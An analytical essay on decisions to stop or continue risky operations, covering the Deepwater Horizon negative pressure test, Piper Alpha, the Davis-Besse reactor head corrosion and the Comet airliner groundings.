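A negative pressure test lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether fluid flows in. At Macondo, the crew pumped seawater down the drill pipe to push the mud upwards, then closed a thick rubber ring in the blowout preventer so that the mud in the riser no longer pressed on the well. They then had to open a valve at the top of the drill pipe, let the pressure fall to zero, close the valve and watch the pressure. It would stay at zero if the cement was sound and climb if fluid was entering the well.

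The crew tried three times to bring the pressure down, and each time it rose again. Just before 5 p.m. they could not get it below 260 psi, and when they closed the valve it rose to 1,262. They then saw that the fluid level in the riser was dropping, which meant that fluid was leaking past the rubber ring. This was a reasonable explanation for the first bad result. They tightened the ring and tried again. The pressure fell to zero but then rose to 773 psi, and about 15 barrels of fluid came out. A calculation would have predicted three to five barrels, but nobody had done one. On the third attempt, the pressure fell nearly to zero and then rose to 1,400 psi over about half an hour.

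The Chief Counsel's Report quotes an expert who called this last result a "conclusive failure". The pressure was roughly what the oil and gas would have produced if there had been no cement in the well.

The men on the rig noticed the 1,400 psi and discussed it at length. The shifts of BP's two well site leaders, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, overlapped that evening. According to their interviews with BP's investigators, Jason Anderson, Transocean's drilling crew supervisor, said the pressure came from a "bladder effect" that happened all the time. Heavy mud in the riser was supposedly pressing on the rubber ring and passing its pressure into the well below. Dewey Revette, who operated the drilling controls, apparently agreed. A BP trainee asked about the theory and accepted the answer.

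The theory was wrong. If the mud had been squeezing the fluid below the ring, opening the valve would have released the pressure permanently. Every industry expert the chief counsel's team consulted said that no such effect exists. It is somewhat uncertain who proposed the theory, because Anderson and Revette died that night and the accounts come from BP's employees. Those accounts agree with one another, but Transocean disputes them.

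Vidrine was uneasy enough to ask for another test, on the kill line, a separate narrow pipe between the rig and the blowout preventer. The crew let its pressure fall to zero and watched for 30 minutes, and nothing flowed. The drill pipe still read 1,400 psi, though both pipes led to the same well and should have given the same reading. Vidrine kept asking about the difference for so long that the crew found it "humorous", but everyone eventually accepted the kill line's result.

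A blocked kill line is one likely reason for that false zero. To separate the mud from the seawater, BP had used 454 barrels of leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock, more than twice the usual volume of such a buffer. This let BP dump the material at sea instead of paying to take it ashore as hazardous waste. Some of it leaked below the blowout preventer, where it could have clogged the line. The crew could have pumped it out and restarted the test, which would have taken time but removed the confusion.

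They had very little to judge the result by. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and the regulator did not require one. BP's instructions for Macondo gave no expected pressures or criteria for passing. Kaluza told investigators that nobody had discussed "what if the negative test fails". The most detailed procedure on the rig, which ended with "If you are not sure, stop and ask", came from a contractor's mud engineer who was mainly working out how much fluid to pump.

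### The call to Houston

Nobody on the rig appears to have called shore to ask about the result. No rule required a call, but BP's staff had called the day before about trouble with the valve at the bottom of the well. Guide later said he would have expected a call about pressures like these.

At 8:52 p.m., about an hour after the test ended, Vidrine spoke to Mark Hafle, a senior BP drilling engineer in Houston. He told Hafle there had been problems with the test but the crew had resolved them. Hafle had live data from the well on a screen and could have looked up the earlier pressures. BOEMRE found that Hafle questioned Vidrine about the test but relied on the assurance that it had succeeded, and named this as a possible contributing cause of the failure to detect the kick.

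Hafle could have objected more easily an hour earlier. By 8:52 the crew had been pumping out mud for 50 minutes, and disagreeing meant reopening a question that the people on the rig considered settled. BP later estimated that at 8:52 the pressure in the well also dropped below that of the oil and gas.

### The last hour

Oil and gas began to enter the well because the cement was leaking and there was too little mud to hold them back. The chief counsel's team later reconstructed the events from data sent ashore before the rig sank, and found that signs of the leak had appeared from about 9 p.m.

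| Time (p.m.) | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 9:01 | Drill pipe pressure begins to rise when it should be falling | The crew keeps pumping |
| 9:08 | Fluid keeps coming out for longer than normal after the pumps stop | A technician checks a camera and sees no flow |
| 9:08–9:14 | Pressure rises about 250 psi with the pumps off | The crew restarts the pumps |
| 9:27 | The kill line reads about 800 psi and the drill pipe about 2,500 | The crew stops the pumps at 9:30 to investigate |
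| 9:30–9:35 | Pressure rises about 550 psi with the pumps off | The crew tries to release it |
| 9:38 | Pressure rises by about 600 psi after they close the valve | Anderson and Revette keep looking for the cause |
| 9:40–9:43 | Mud overflows onto the rig floor | Anderson begins closing the blowout preventer |
| 9:49 | First explosion | |

The early signs were easier to miss than the table suggests. The simplest way to detect a kick is to compare how much fluid goes into a well with how much comes out. That evening the crew was emptying tanks, moving fluid between pits and running cranes that made the rig sway, which all disturbed these measurements. After 9:10 they sent the returning fluid overboard, bypassing one of the flow meters. The displays did not do the calculations automatically, and someone had to set the alarms by hand. In a study of 48 earlier deepwater kicks in the Gulf, only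 one had happened while a crew was abandoning a well, so a kick at this stage would have seemed unlikely.

At 9:30, though, the crew did stop work. Revette and Anderson saw the difference between the two pressures and shut down the pumps to find out why. That would have made many jobs safe, but it could not prevent this accident because it left a well full of light seawater open to the oil and gas below, and the flow continued. They needed to close the blowout preventer, and they had 10 to 13 minutes to do it before mud reached the rig floor. The crew apparently did not check directly whether fluid was coming out of the well, a basic step that would have shown them the kick.

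### Whose failure it was

The inquiries largely agree on the sequence of events but disagree about what best explains it. BOEMRE listed BP and Transocean staff's misreading of the negative pressure tests as a cause of the loss of control. Its contributing causes of the blowout included the crew's failure to stop work "after encountering multiple hazards and warnings" and BP's decisions to save money or time without planning for the consequences. It classed BP's failure to send the rig complete test procedures in good time as only a possible contributing cause.

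The chief counsel's team gave management much more weight. It traced all the technical failures to management errors by the companies, including BP's last-minute changes of plan and Transocean's lack of training in kick detection. It concluded that better management would almost certainly have prevented the blowout.

In its third volume on the disaster, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board also examined risk management, corporate governance and safety culture. It found evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour explanations that fit existing beliefs, in how the crew handled the test. It also found that BP and Transocean both had stronger risk management systems on paper than they applied at Macondo.

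BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* is narrower. Its four main analyses cover the failure to seal the well, the undetected flow, the ignition of the gas and the failure of the blowout preventer. None focuses on BP's budget, schedule or onshore management. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011) reported that BP responded to BOEMRE's findings by saying the accident had "multiple causes, involving multiple parties", and named Transocean and Halliburton. BP was right, but it didn't explain which of those causes made the others more likely. It had an obvious interest in sharing the blame, and the regulator had an interest too, because under its former name it had approved BP's plan for abandoning the well.

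BOEMRE blamed the crew for not stopping work just after writing that it had found no evidence that they were aware of the day's multiple anomalies. That statement can't be literally true, because they argued about one of those anomalies for much of the evening. It makes more sense if it means that they did not understand what the readings implied. But in that case, stop-work authority could not have helped much, since a worker uses it only after recognising a danger. A week after the blowout, Kaluza was still defending the bladder effect and calling the test results "rock solid", which suggests that he sincerely but mistakenly believed the test had passed and so had no reason to stop the job.

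Fear is another possible reason for silence. In March 2010 the auditing firm Lloyd's Register assessed safety on the rig for Transocean. In the results BOEMRE quotes, the auditors described a strong team culture with high levels of mutual trust. Their main worry was that crews might wrongly believe they knew about all the hazards: "They don't know what they don't know." Workmates who trust each other can still fear managers ashore. But the surviving accounts of the test describe no one who wanted to stop and was afraid to, though many of the people who could have said so died. The accounts do suggest that trust made the mistake worse. Kaluza told investigators that if Anderson had seen the bladder effect so many times, it must be real.

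The test itself also shows little sign of haste. It took about three hours, and the crew repeated it. Commercial pressure seems to have done most of its harm earlier. The plan for the sleeve increased the load on the cement, and the leftover plugging material probably helped produce the zero reading that persuaded everyone. Those savings made the well more dangerous and the test more confusing, whether or not anyone hurried the crew that evening.

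The facts mostly support the chief counsel's reading, but another crew might have acted differently. Other BP well site leaders routinely calculated the expected pressures before a test, and one said that he stayed on the rig floor throughout. Kaluza was away for much of the preparation. Transocean argued that its crew were tradesmen who could not have been expected to interpret a complex test, but the chief counsel's team replied that the company expected them to recognise a kick while drilling, and rising pressure with the pumps off is a warning in both situations. Even so, whether the rig stopped depended on the habits of whoever was on shift, because the companies had not set a result that would halt the job. BP had stopped on 9 April, when it had a clear limit to compare its measurements with.

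### Piper Alpha and the platforms that kept producing

The people who could have stopped the work at Macondo did not recognise the danger. When Piper Alpha caught fire in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, managers on neighbouring platforms knew it was in trouble but kept their oil and gas flowing towards it. The fire killed 167 people, including two rescuers. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, and the government published his report in November 1990 (Hansard, 1990).

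The Piper Alpha disaster began when workers restarted a pump that was missing a safety valve. They had taken the pump out of service for repair and had also removed the valve from its pipework, leaving a loosely fitted cover in its place. Each job had its own permit, a form meant to keep equipment out of use until the work was finished, but neither permit mentioned the other. When the working pump failed that night, the control room knew only about the repair permit and had the pump under repair returned to service. Gas escaped past the cover and ignited, according to a summary of Cullen's findings in the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005). Taking the pump out of service had been sound, but the people who restarted it did not know everything that had to be done first.

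Piper Alpha stood at the centre of a network of pipelines that linked it to the Claymore platform and Texaco's Tartan platform. *Piper Alpha Lessons for Life Cycle Safety Management* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) reports that the gas pipeline from Tartan was 11.5 miles long and held about 450 tonnes. The first explosion broke oil pipes on Piper Alpha, and the pressurised lines from the other platforms fed the leaks.

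The managers of those platforms did not know how bad the fire was. They assumed that someone would tell them to shut down if necessary, but the explosion had cut off communication from Piper Alpha, where that message would most likely have come from. They took between 30 and 60 minutes to shut down. The platforms had different owners or operators, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety notes that their managers had no training for an emergency on somebody else's platform. The survivor's account of Claymore's manager waiting for permission from shore fits this pattern. Whatever their formal authority, the managers thought the decision belonged to someone else.

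Money does not explain the delay very well. Even a platform earning $5 million a day, as Piper Alpha did at its peak, would have deferred only about $200,000 of income by closing for an hour. A longer shutdown would have cost more, and a manager could not be sure how long it would last. But on these figures, stopping unnecessarily for an hour was a small loss compared with the danger to the 226 people on a burning platform.

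It is less clear how much an earlier stop would have helped. The first explosion came at about 10 p.m. The gas line from Tartan burst at 10:20 and the one to Claymore at 11:20, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin. Closing the wells on the other platforms could not have emptied these lines in time, because the gas already in them would have taken days to release safely. Stopping the flow of oil within a few minutes might have weakened the fire that was heating the gas pipes, but the Tartan line burst before any of the neighbouring platforms stopped.

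On Piper Alpha itself, 81 people died of smoke inhalation in the crew quarters while they waited for instructions that never came. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Cullen criticised Occidental, the platform's operator, for taking the absence of reported problems as a sign that its permit system was working. The managers on the other platforms treated silence from Piper Alpha in much the same way and kept producing until someone told them to stop. Under a standing order to shut down whenever a connected platform was on fire and out of contact, they would have needed a reason to keep producing instead of a reason to stop. They would also have lost some production each time the fire turned out to be small.

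## Davis-Besse: a nuclear operator that put off a shutdown

FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, had months to stop, whereas the crew at Macondo and the managers around Piper Alpha had hours or minutes. Its regulator was openly asking for an inspection that required a shutdown, but the company spent the autumn of 2001 arguing for a later date. It shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002, and less than three weeks later workers found a hole in the reactor's lid.

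### The regulator's request

At Davis-Besse, water at about 600°F and 2,000 psi carries heat away from the nuclear fuel inside a thick steel vessel. A domed steel lid, the reactor vessel head, closes the top. Sixty-nine metal tubes called nozzles pass through the head, and most of them guide the control rods that stop the nuclear reaction. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction but corrodes ordinary steel. A thin stainless steel lining protects the inside of the head, but acid that leaks through a cracked nozzle can reach the ordinary steel behind the lining.

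In early 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks that ran around its nozzles instead of along them. Such a crack can grow until the nozzle breaks off and shoots out of the head, leaving a hole through which coolant escapes. The fuel could then melt if the backup cooling systems also failed. In August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, sent operators a bulletin, *Circumferential Cracking of Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Penetration Nozzles* (2001). It asked the operators of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or explain why the reactors could run safely until a later inspection.

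The NRC's inspector general reported in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002) that staff had picked 31 December because it gave companies five months to book scarce equipment and specialists without too much expense. One engineer said the date had "no magical technical basis".

FirstEnergy replied in September that it would inspect at its next refuelling outage, planned for 30 March 2002. It argued that earlier inspections showed the head was sound, but NRC staff found its photographs too poor to rely on. The company also cited the cost of an unplanned shutdown, the winter electricity supply, the shortage of specialists and the extra radiation that inspectors would receive, which was a real safety drawback of stopping early.

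By mid-November, the operators of ten of the 12 reactors had inspected them or agreed to do so by the deadline, and another had a 19-day extension, which left only Davis-Besse. Inspections had found cracks in all six of the other reactors by the same manufacturer, and the NRC told FirstEnergy that Davis-Besse very probably had cracks too.

### A draft order and a counter-offer

On 16 November, the director of the NRC's reactor office sent a draft shutdown order to superiors, and it reached the commissioners five days later. The draft stated that "a potentially hazardous condition exists", and the agency's lawyers did not object to it. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that the NRC had issued only one such order to an operating plant in its 28-year history. That was in 1987, after the agency discovered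 control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

The president of FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary told the inspector general that an order was unnecessary. Shortly before the draft order went to the commissioners, he had promised the director that a telephone call would be enough to close the plant by the end of December if NRC staff were still unconvinced. The director confirmed that the company had offered to close voluntarily. But the senior NRC manager who called around 27 November said that the order was with the commissioners and asked whether the company could offer anything to prevent it. FirstEnergy sent a list that afternoon.

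The company offered to shut the reactor down by 16 February, saying it could not get new fuel any sooner. Until then it would run it at 598°F instead of 605°F to slow any cracking, keep backup systems available by doing less maintenance on them, and dedicate an operator to respond if a nozzle failed.

Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met to consider whether to accept the offer or go ahead with the order. The manager in charge first asked them to choose between the two, and three people voted for the order. The manager then asked whether they thought a nozzle would break off, or anything else serious would happen, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely. The three dissenters later told the director that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection. On 29 November the director accepted the offer, and the NRC never issued the order.

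### How the burden of proof moved

The bulletin had put the burden of proof on the companies, which had to inspect or show why they could wait. The law also allows the NRC to act whenever it lacks "reasonable assurance" that a plant is safe. By late November, though, NRC staff were trying to show that Davis-Besse would be unsafe after a particular day. When the commissioners' aides asked why the plant could run safely on 31 December but not in early January, nobody could answer, because the date wasn't based on a calculation of crack growth.

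Almost any deadline would have failed that test. A slowly growing crack is only slightly more dangerous next week than this week, so each short extension looks harmless. The staff had good reason to want an inspection soon and needed to pick some date, but they let the weak case for 31 December undermine the much stronger case for inspecting.

Many of them also told the inspector general that they were unwilling to act without absolute proof that the company had broken a rule. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through a nozzle, and FirstEnergy itself estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking. But nobody had seen a leak, and looking for one required shutting down the reactor, a situation GAO called a Catch-22.

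An inspection was certain to happen eventually, so the NRC and FirstEnergy had only the date left to settle. They agreed on a date within three days of the midpoint between 31 December and 30 March. The fuel supply may explain that choice, but it was not based on a safety analysis. The company's other concessions were of doubtful value. One NRC official called them "window dressing", since such a small drop in temperature over seven weeks would hardly affect a crack. Staff did think the dedicated operator would help, but after accepting the offer they learned that FirstEnergy meant someone who would also have other duties.

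The NRC also had an estimate of the risk:

```
Cracked nozzle causes a loss of coolant:  1 in 50 per year
Loss of coolant then damages the core:    1 in 370
Both: 1/50 × 1/370 = 1 in 18,500 per year
```

The NRC estimated that the seven-week delay added a risk of core damage of about 1 in 200,000, although simple proportion gives a figure nearer 1 in 140,000. Even the lower figure was ten times the limit in NRC guidance on relaxing a plant's technical rules. NRC officials replied that the risk was temporary and that they had accepted much higher risks elsewhere. GAO's consultants found a worse problem with the estimate, which ignored corrosion of the head. They also thought a proper uncertainty analysis would have shown that the estimate was of little use. Some officials relied on it heavily, and at least one disregarded it.

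### What the inspection found

After the shutdown, tests found cracks in five nozzles, and in three of them the cracks went through the wall. On 5 March workers were repairing one of these nozzles when the repair machine unexpectedly turned 15 degrees. The nozzle had tilted and was leaning against its neighbour. The next day they removed the nozzle, washed the boric acid off the head and saw a large cavity.

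An NRC inspection team (2002) reported that the cavity was 5 to 7 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide. Acid had eaten through the full 6.63 inches of steel and left only the stainless steel lining, which was 0.24 to 0.38 inches thick. The head's designers had added the lining to resist corrosion and had not counted on it to hold any pressure. The lining had bulged about 0.12 inches into the cavity, and GAO reported that it showed evidence of cracking.

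In 2004 the NRC made a preliminary estimate that the head could have lasted 2 to 13 months after 16 February. If so, the reactor would have reached FirstEnergy's preferred date of 30 March, but perhaps with less than three weeks to spare. The agency warned that it knew little about how fast the corrosion and cracks were growing.

The inspection found the cavity by accident, because the NRC had asked companies to look for cracks and had not expected corrosion on this scale. Signs of the corrosion had been appearing for years. Between late 1998 and May 2001, staff cleaned boric acid off the air coolers in the reactor building 28 times, and they came to treat this as routine maintenance. Rust appeared in the filters of the radiation monitors. In 2000, according to a FirstEnergy official, the company showed an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the head. The inspector did not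 remember them but told GAO they would not have seemed significant at the time.

Staying within an NRC limit added to the false confidence at Davis-Besse. A rule dating from 1973 allowed the plant to lose up to one gallon of coolant a minute from unidentified leaks, and it stayed below that. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. The limit was as clear as the one that led BP to stop drilling at Macondo on 9 April, but it was much too high to reveal this fault.

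### Whether money decided the date

The inspector general concluded that the NRC let the plant run past 31 December largely to spare FirstEnergy the expense of an early shutdown. Staff acknowledged considering the company's costs, and the director had discussed those costs with the company's president. One of the agency's formal goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on the companies it regulated.

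NRC chairman Richard Meserve (2003) replied for the whole Commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He accepted part of one finding, agreeing that staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the company's measures. He called the other findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He wrote that staff had agreed unanimously that running the reactor until 16 February posed no significant safety concern, and that the bulletin had always allowed companies to argue for a later date. He also objected to judging the decision by corrosion that nobody at the NRC knew about at the time.

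Meserve was right about the cracks. Of the 24 that FirstEnergy found, only one ran around a nozzle, and it went about halfway through the wall. The unanimous vote is weaker support for his account, because it was on a narrower question than the one that had just divided the same people. GAO found no records that could confirm or refute the inspector general's finding about money. Staff had kept no minutes of the meeting, and the agency did not send FirstEnergy its written reasons until a year later. The evidence fits an explanation between the two accounts, in which staff sincerely thought the February date was safe but considered it only because the company wanted to avoid the cost of an earlier shutdown.

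### False statements

The NRC was also working from false information. In a *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006) with the Department of Justice, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC between September and November 2001. In one letter, they wrote that the company had inspected the entire head in 1996. The engineer who did that inspection approved the letter, although he had made a videotape showing that parts of the head were out of reach. In another letter, they wrote that staff had cleaned the head in 2000 to prepare it for the next inspection, but staff had left substantial deposits of acid on it.

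The company's risk assessment also assumed that the 1996 inspection had been nearly complete. Making a company prove that its plant is safe works only if the company gives honest evidence, and in this case it controlled most of the evidence. A grand jury indicted two employees and a contractor, according to the Department of Justice's announcement, *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006).

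### The cost of stopping early and the cost of waiting

Davis-Besse stayed shut for just over two years. GAO's figures and the two penalties give the bill:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Repairs, maintenance and other work | $293 million |
| Electricity to replace the plant's output | $348 million |
| NRC penalty, 2005 | $5.45 million |
| Penalty under the 2006 agreement | $28 million |
| **Total** | **About $674 million** |

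The company could not legally pass either penalty on to its customers, as the Toledo Blade reported in *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006).

In the autumn of 2001, plant staff compared a 45-day outage starting in January with the planned 34-day outage in late March. They expected the January outage to cost more, mainly because of replacement electricity. The agreement does not give the difference, but GAO reports that replacement power for a routine 42-day outage cost about $23 million, or roughly $550,000 a day. At that rate, the 11 extra days would have cost about $6 million, though winter prices could have made the difference several times larger. Even a whole extra outage, at about $60 million, would have cost less than a tenth of the final bill.

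That comparison makes stopping in December look better than it was. The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, so an inspection in December would have found much the same hole, and FirstEnergy would have paid for most of the same repairs. Stopping then would have spared the public seven weeks of a reactor running with only the lining intact at one spot on its head. If FirstEnergy had agreed to stop from the start, it would also have had no reason to make the false statements that cost it $28 million.

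The company could have saved much more money by acting years earlier. Staff did not fully inspect or clean the head during the outages of 1996, 1998 and 2000, and the restart schedule limited how much acid they could remove. For over a decade the company also put off a modification that would have made the head easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost. Extending those outages would have cost little because the reactor was already shut down.

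After workers found the hole, the burden of proof moved back to FirstEnergy, which could not restart Davis-Besse without the NRC's approval. It had to replace the head, correct the programmes that had failed and show that its attitude to safety had changed. The company concluded from its own investigation that managers had put too much emphasis on production, and ten managers and executives left, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in March 2004, on condition that an independent assessor review its safety culture every year for five years.

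GAO also urged the NRC to write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down. The NRC replied that its existing guidance was sufficient. But GAO later noted that in September 2005 the agency began a trial of a new process for risk-based decisions that its other procedures did not cover, and instructed staff using it to record their analysis and its uncertainties.

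## The Comet airliner: a grounding lifted before the cause was known

BOAC, Britain's state-owned long-distance airline, stopped flying its Comet jets as soon as it heard that one had crashed in January 1954. Nobody had ordered it to, and it acted faster than FirstEnergy, which put off stopping for months. The airline spent ten weeks examining and modifying the aircraft, then put them back into service without knowing what had caused the crash. Sixteen days later, a second Comet crashed in very similar circumstances.

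On 2 May 1952, the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. To be economical, it had to cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the time. Its cabin therefore had to hold air at up to 8.25 psi above the outside pressure, about 50% more than usual. This load came on and off with every flight. On 2 May 1953, a Comet broke up in a violent storm near Calcutta. An Indian court attributed the accident to the gusts or to the pilot's handling of them. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a page by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists it as the first of three structural break-ups.

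### Elba and the list of suspects

On 10 January 1954 the Comet known as Yoke Peter left Rome for London. It broke up while climbing through about 27,000 feet and fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 29 passengers and six crew. Lord Cohen, a senior judge, later led a public inquiry, and the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955) sets out the inquiry's evidence and findings.

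The government had not withdrawn the Comet's certificate of airworthiness, so BOAC's halt was voluntary. The Spectator's *The Comet* (1954) praised the airline's plan for a "minute and unhurried technical examination". Mechanics stripped the aircraft down and, according to the newsreel commentary in Learning on Screen's *Comets grounded for Examination* (1954), checked the parts for metal fatigue, which is gradual cracking under repeated loads.

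Charles Abell, a senior BOAC engineer, chaired a committee from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which certified aircraft designs. The committee had little wreckage to study, so it listed everything that might have brought the aircraft down and dealt with each in turn.

| Possible cause | What the committee did |
|---|---|
| Violent vibration of the control surfaces | Ordered a special inspection of the surfaces and their mechanism |
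| Structural failure in a gust | Surveyed every part that past experience made suspect |
| Faulty flying controls | Investigated the hydraulic units and linkages |
| Metal fatigue, mainly in the wing | Ordered one modification and two special inspections |
| A burst cabin | Reviewed damage and repairs, and considered defects in the window panels |
| Fire around the engines | Removed every fire risk its members could think of |

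The committee thought fire was the most likely cause. It also had steel plate fitted around the turbines in case a blade broke off, though no engine of that type had ever lost one.

The committee considered both fatigue and a burst cabin as possible causes, but did not suspect that fatigue had burst the cabin. Gusts load a wing many times in a flight, while the cabin is pressurised only once, so the wing seemed much more likely to crack. De Havilland had also pressurised a section of cabin 18,000 times, and its designers thought this removed any doubt about cabin fatigue.

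On 19 February BOAC's chairman, Sir Miles Thomas, wrote to Alan Lennox-Boyd, the minister responsible for aviation. He said that if no cause had emerged by the time the work was complete, the airline would have taken every possible step. Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, told the minister that no definite reason for the accident had been established, but that "modifications are being embodied to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". A second advisory body, the Air Safety Board, also recommended a return to normal service. On 8 March Lennox-Boyd announced the restart, subject to test flights, according to Hansard (1954), the record of debates in Parliament. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March.

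On 8 April another Comet, Yoke Yoke, left Rome for Cairo on charter to South African Airways. It crashed near Naples towards the end of its climb to 35,000 feet, killing 14 passengers and seven crew. BOAC suspended its Comet flights again that night. Hansard (1954) records that by 12 April the minister had withdrawn the Comet's airworthiness certificates, which made the voluntary halt mandatory.

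Yoke Yoke had gone through the special checks and modifications. On 15 February engineers had pumped its cabin up to 11 psi, a third above the working pressure, and it had held. Yoke Peter had passed the same test two months before it broke up. The test showed that a cabin could withstand that pressure on the day, but not how many more flights it would last.

### The tank at Farnborough

The government gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its research centre at Farnborough, under Sir Arnold Hall. Both aircraft had been lost near the top of the climb. The second had been lost despite the modifications made after Elba, which seemed to rule out many explanations other than fatigue. On 18 April Hall decided to test a whole cabin for fatigue.

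His staff put a Comet called Yoke Uncle in a large tank and filled both the tank and the cabin with water. They repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of a flight, then let it out, while flexing the wings to imitate gusts. A cabin full of compressed air would have burst like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. Water hardly compresses, so the cabin would split much less violently and investigators could see where the crack began.

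Testing started in early June. Yoke Uncle had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and its cabin split after the equivalent of another 1,830. The crack began at the corner of a window, where the metal showed signs of fatigue. Measurements suggested a stress there of about 43,000 psi in normal flight, roughly two-thirds of what would break the metal in a single pull. De Havilland had calculated 28,000 psi, but this was an average over two or three inches of metal near the corner, so it was lower than the peak stress at the edge.

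Yoke Uncle lasted 3,060 flights, while Yoke Peter had made 1,290 and Yoke Yoke 900. The highest figure is just over three times the lowest, but highly stressed structures built to the same drawings can differ in fatigue life by a factor of at least nine. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, still found it improbable that two aircraft had failed so early, but he could not suggest another cause.

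The wreckage confirmed that fatigue had caused the loss of Yoke Peter. In August an Italian fishing boat recovered a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue at a bolt hole beside a window, and other pieces showed that the cabin had burst before the wings broke off. Yoke Yoke lay more than 500 fathoms down, too deep to salvage, so Cohen could conclude only that it was "at least possible" that the same fault had destroyed it.

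### Why the earlier tests misled de Havilland

De Havilland had tested sections of the cabin at 16.5 psi, twice the working pressure, although British rules required a proof test at only a third above working pressure. The company and the Air Registration Board both believed that a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue in service. When experts began to doubt that belief in 1952 and 1953, de Havilland repeatedly pressurised the front test section. It lasted 18,000 cycles, compared with the 10,000 flights expected in an aircraft's life.

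But engineers had already pumped this same section up to twice the working pressure. That had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners slightly, which reduced the stress there at normal pressure afterwards. The strength test had therefore made the section more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft carrying passengers. Yoke Uncle had never been above 11 psi, so it did not have this protection.

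De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that the earlier loading might have lengthened the section's life, but he thought 18,000 cycles left ample room for error. The court found this reasonable given what was known at the time. It added that stiff bulkheads at the ends of the test sections, some close to the windows, had also made the results less reliable. The 18,000-cycle test had ended with a fatigue crack at the corner of a window, the same kind of place where Yoke Uncle later failed, but the engineers paid much less attention to how the section broke than to how long it had lasted.

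In February 1955 the government told Parliament that the original Comets could not return to airline service without extensive and costly changes (Hansard, 1955). De Havilland planned thicker metal and redesigned windows for later versions, and tank tests of whole cabins became a general requirement.

### Whether BOAC should have waited

BOAC asked to resume flights, and the minister agreed after consulting the two boards. These approvals were less independent than they appear. The Air Registration Board had representatives on Abell's committee, and its rules reserved seats for airlines, manufacturers and insurers. Its chairman, Brabazon, also sat on the Air Safety Board, as did Hall, who would soon lead the search for the cause.

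The burden of proof also shifted during the ten weeks. In January BOAC kept its Comets on the ground because they might be dangerous. By March the Air Safety Board saw "no justification for imposing special restrictions", and Brabazon's board saw no reason why services should not resume. Both boards now required a reason to keep the Comet grounded, and they apparently did not consider an unexplained crash sufficient.

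The inquiry's report does not give the cost of the delay. Time's *Comet on the Bench* reported that after the second grounding BOAC had to close its South American routes and lost $280,000 a week in fares. At that rate the first grounding would have lost it about $2.8 million in fares, but the airline also saved the expense of flying. Hansard's *BOAC Constellation Aircraft* puts the net loss at only £81,000 when BOAC's Constellations stood idle for 49 days in 1946. The Press's *Return of Comet Airliners* (1954) reported that BOAC made a £65,000 profit in the first quarter of its next financial year with the Comets grounded, so it could evidently survive a longer halt.

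De Havilland had more at stake than the airline. Time magazine valued its orders for the next two versions of the Comet at $71 million, including three aircraft for Pan American, and Boeing was about to fly its first jet transport. After the crash near Naples, de Havilland suspended all work on those versions. Both companies had strong reasons to want the Comet flying again in March, but nothing in the inquiry's record shows that the date was chosen for financial reasons.

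Cohen blamed nobody for the restart. Both expert boards had recommended it, he wrote, and engineers had dealt with every feature they then considered dangerous. There had been only one unexplained Comet accident, and airlines did not normally ground a whole type for that, so BOAC had already been more cautious than usual. Nobody in March expected the navy to recover as much wreckage as it did, so a promise to wait until the cause was known might have grounded the Comet permanently.

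This is a strong defence of the people involved, but it passes over a weakness in their reasoning. They had fixed everything they could think of, and treated that as nearly the same as having fixed the cause. Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours by April, or roughly 8,000 flights of about three hours. One unexplained loss in that many flights gives a crude estimate of the danger:

```
risk per flight after restart
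  = chance that the modifications missed the cause × 1/8,000
```

If there was a 1 in 10 chance that they had missed the cause, the risk was 1 in 80,000 per flight, or about a 10% chance of losing another aircraft over the next 8,000 flights. If the chance of having missed it was 50%, the chance of losing another aircraft over roughly the same number of flights was also about 50%. These figures are uncertain because the rate comes from a single accident and the formula doesn't account for fatigue getting worse as aircraft age. The Air Safety Board had also conceded that the Calcutta and Elba accidents might share a cause, which would double the estimated rate. In the passages that the inquiry printed, neither board gave a figure for the chance that the list was incomplete.

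Better evidence was also on its way. The navy raised the wing section with its engines on 15 March, and the engines reached de Havilland on 21 March, two days before passenger flights resumed. Examination eventually ruled out the engines as the cause and showed that the fire had started after the aircraft broke up, so the committee's favoured theory was wrong. Waiting a few more weeks might have shown that the cause was still unknown, but probably would not have identified it, because the decisive piece of the cabin was not recovered until August.

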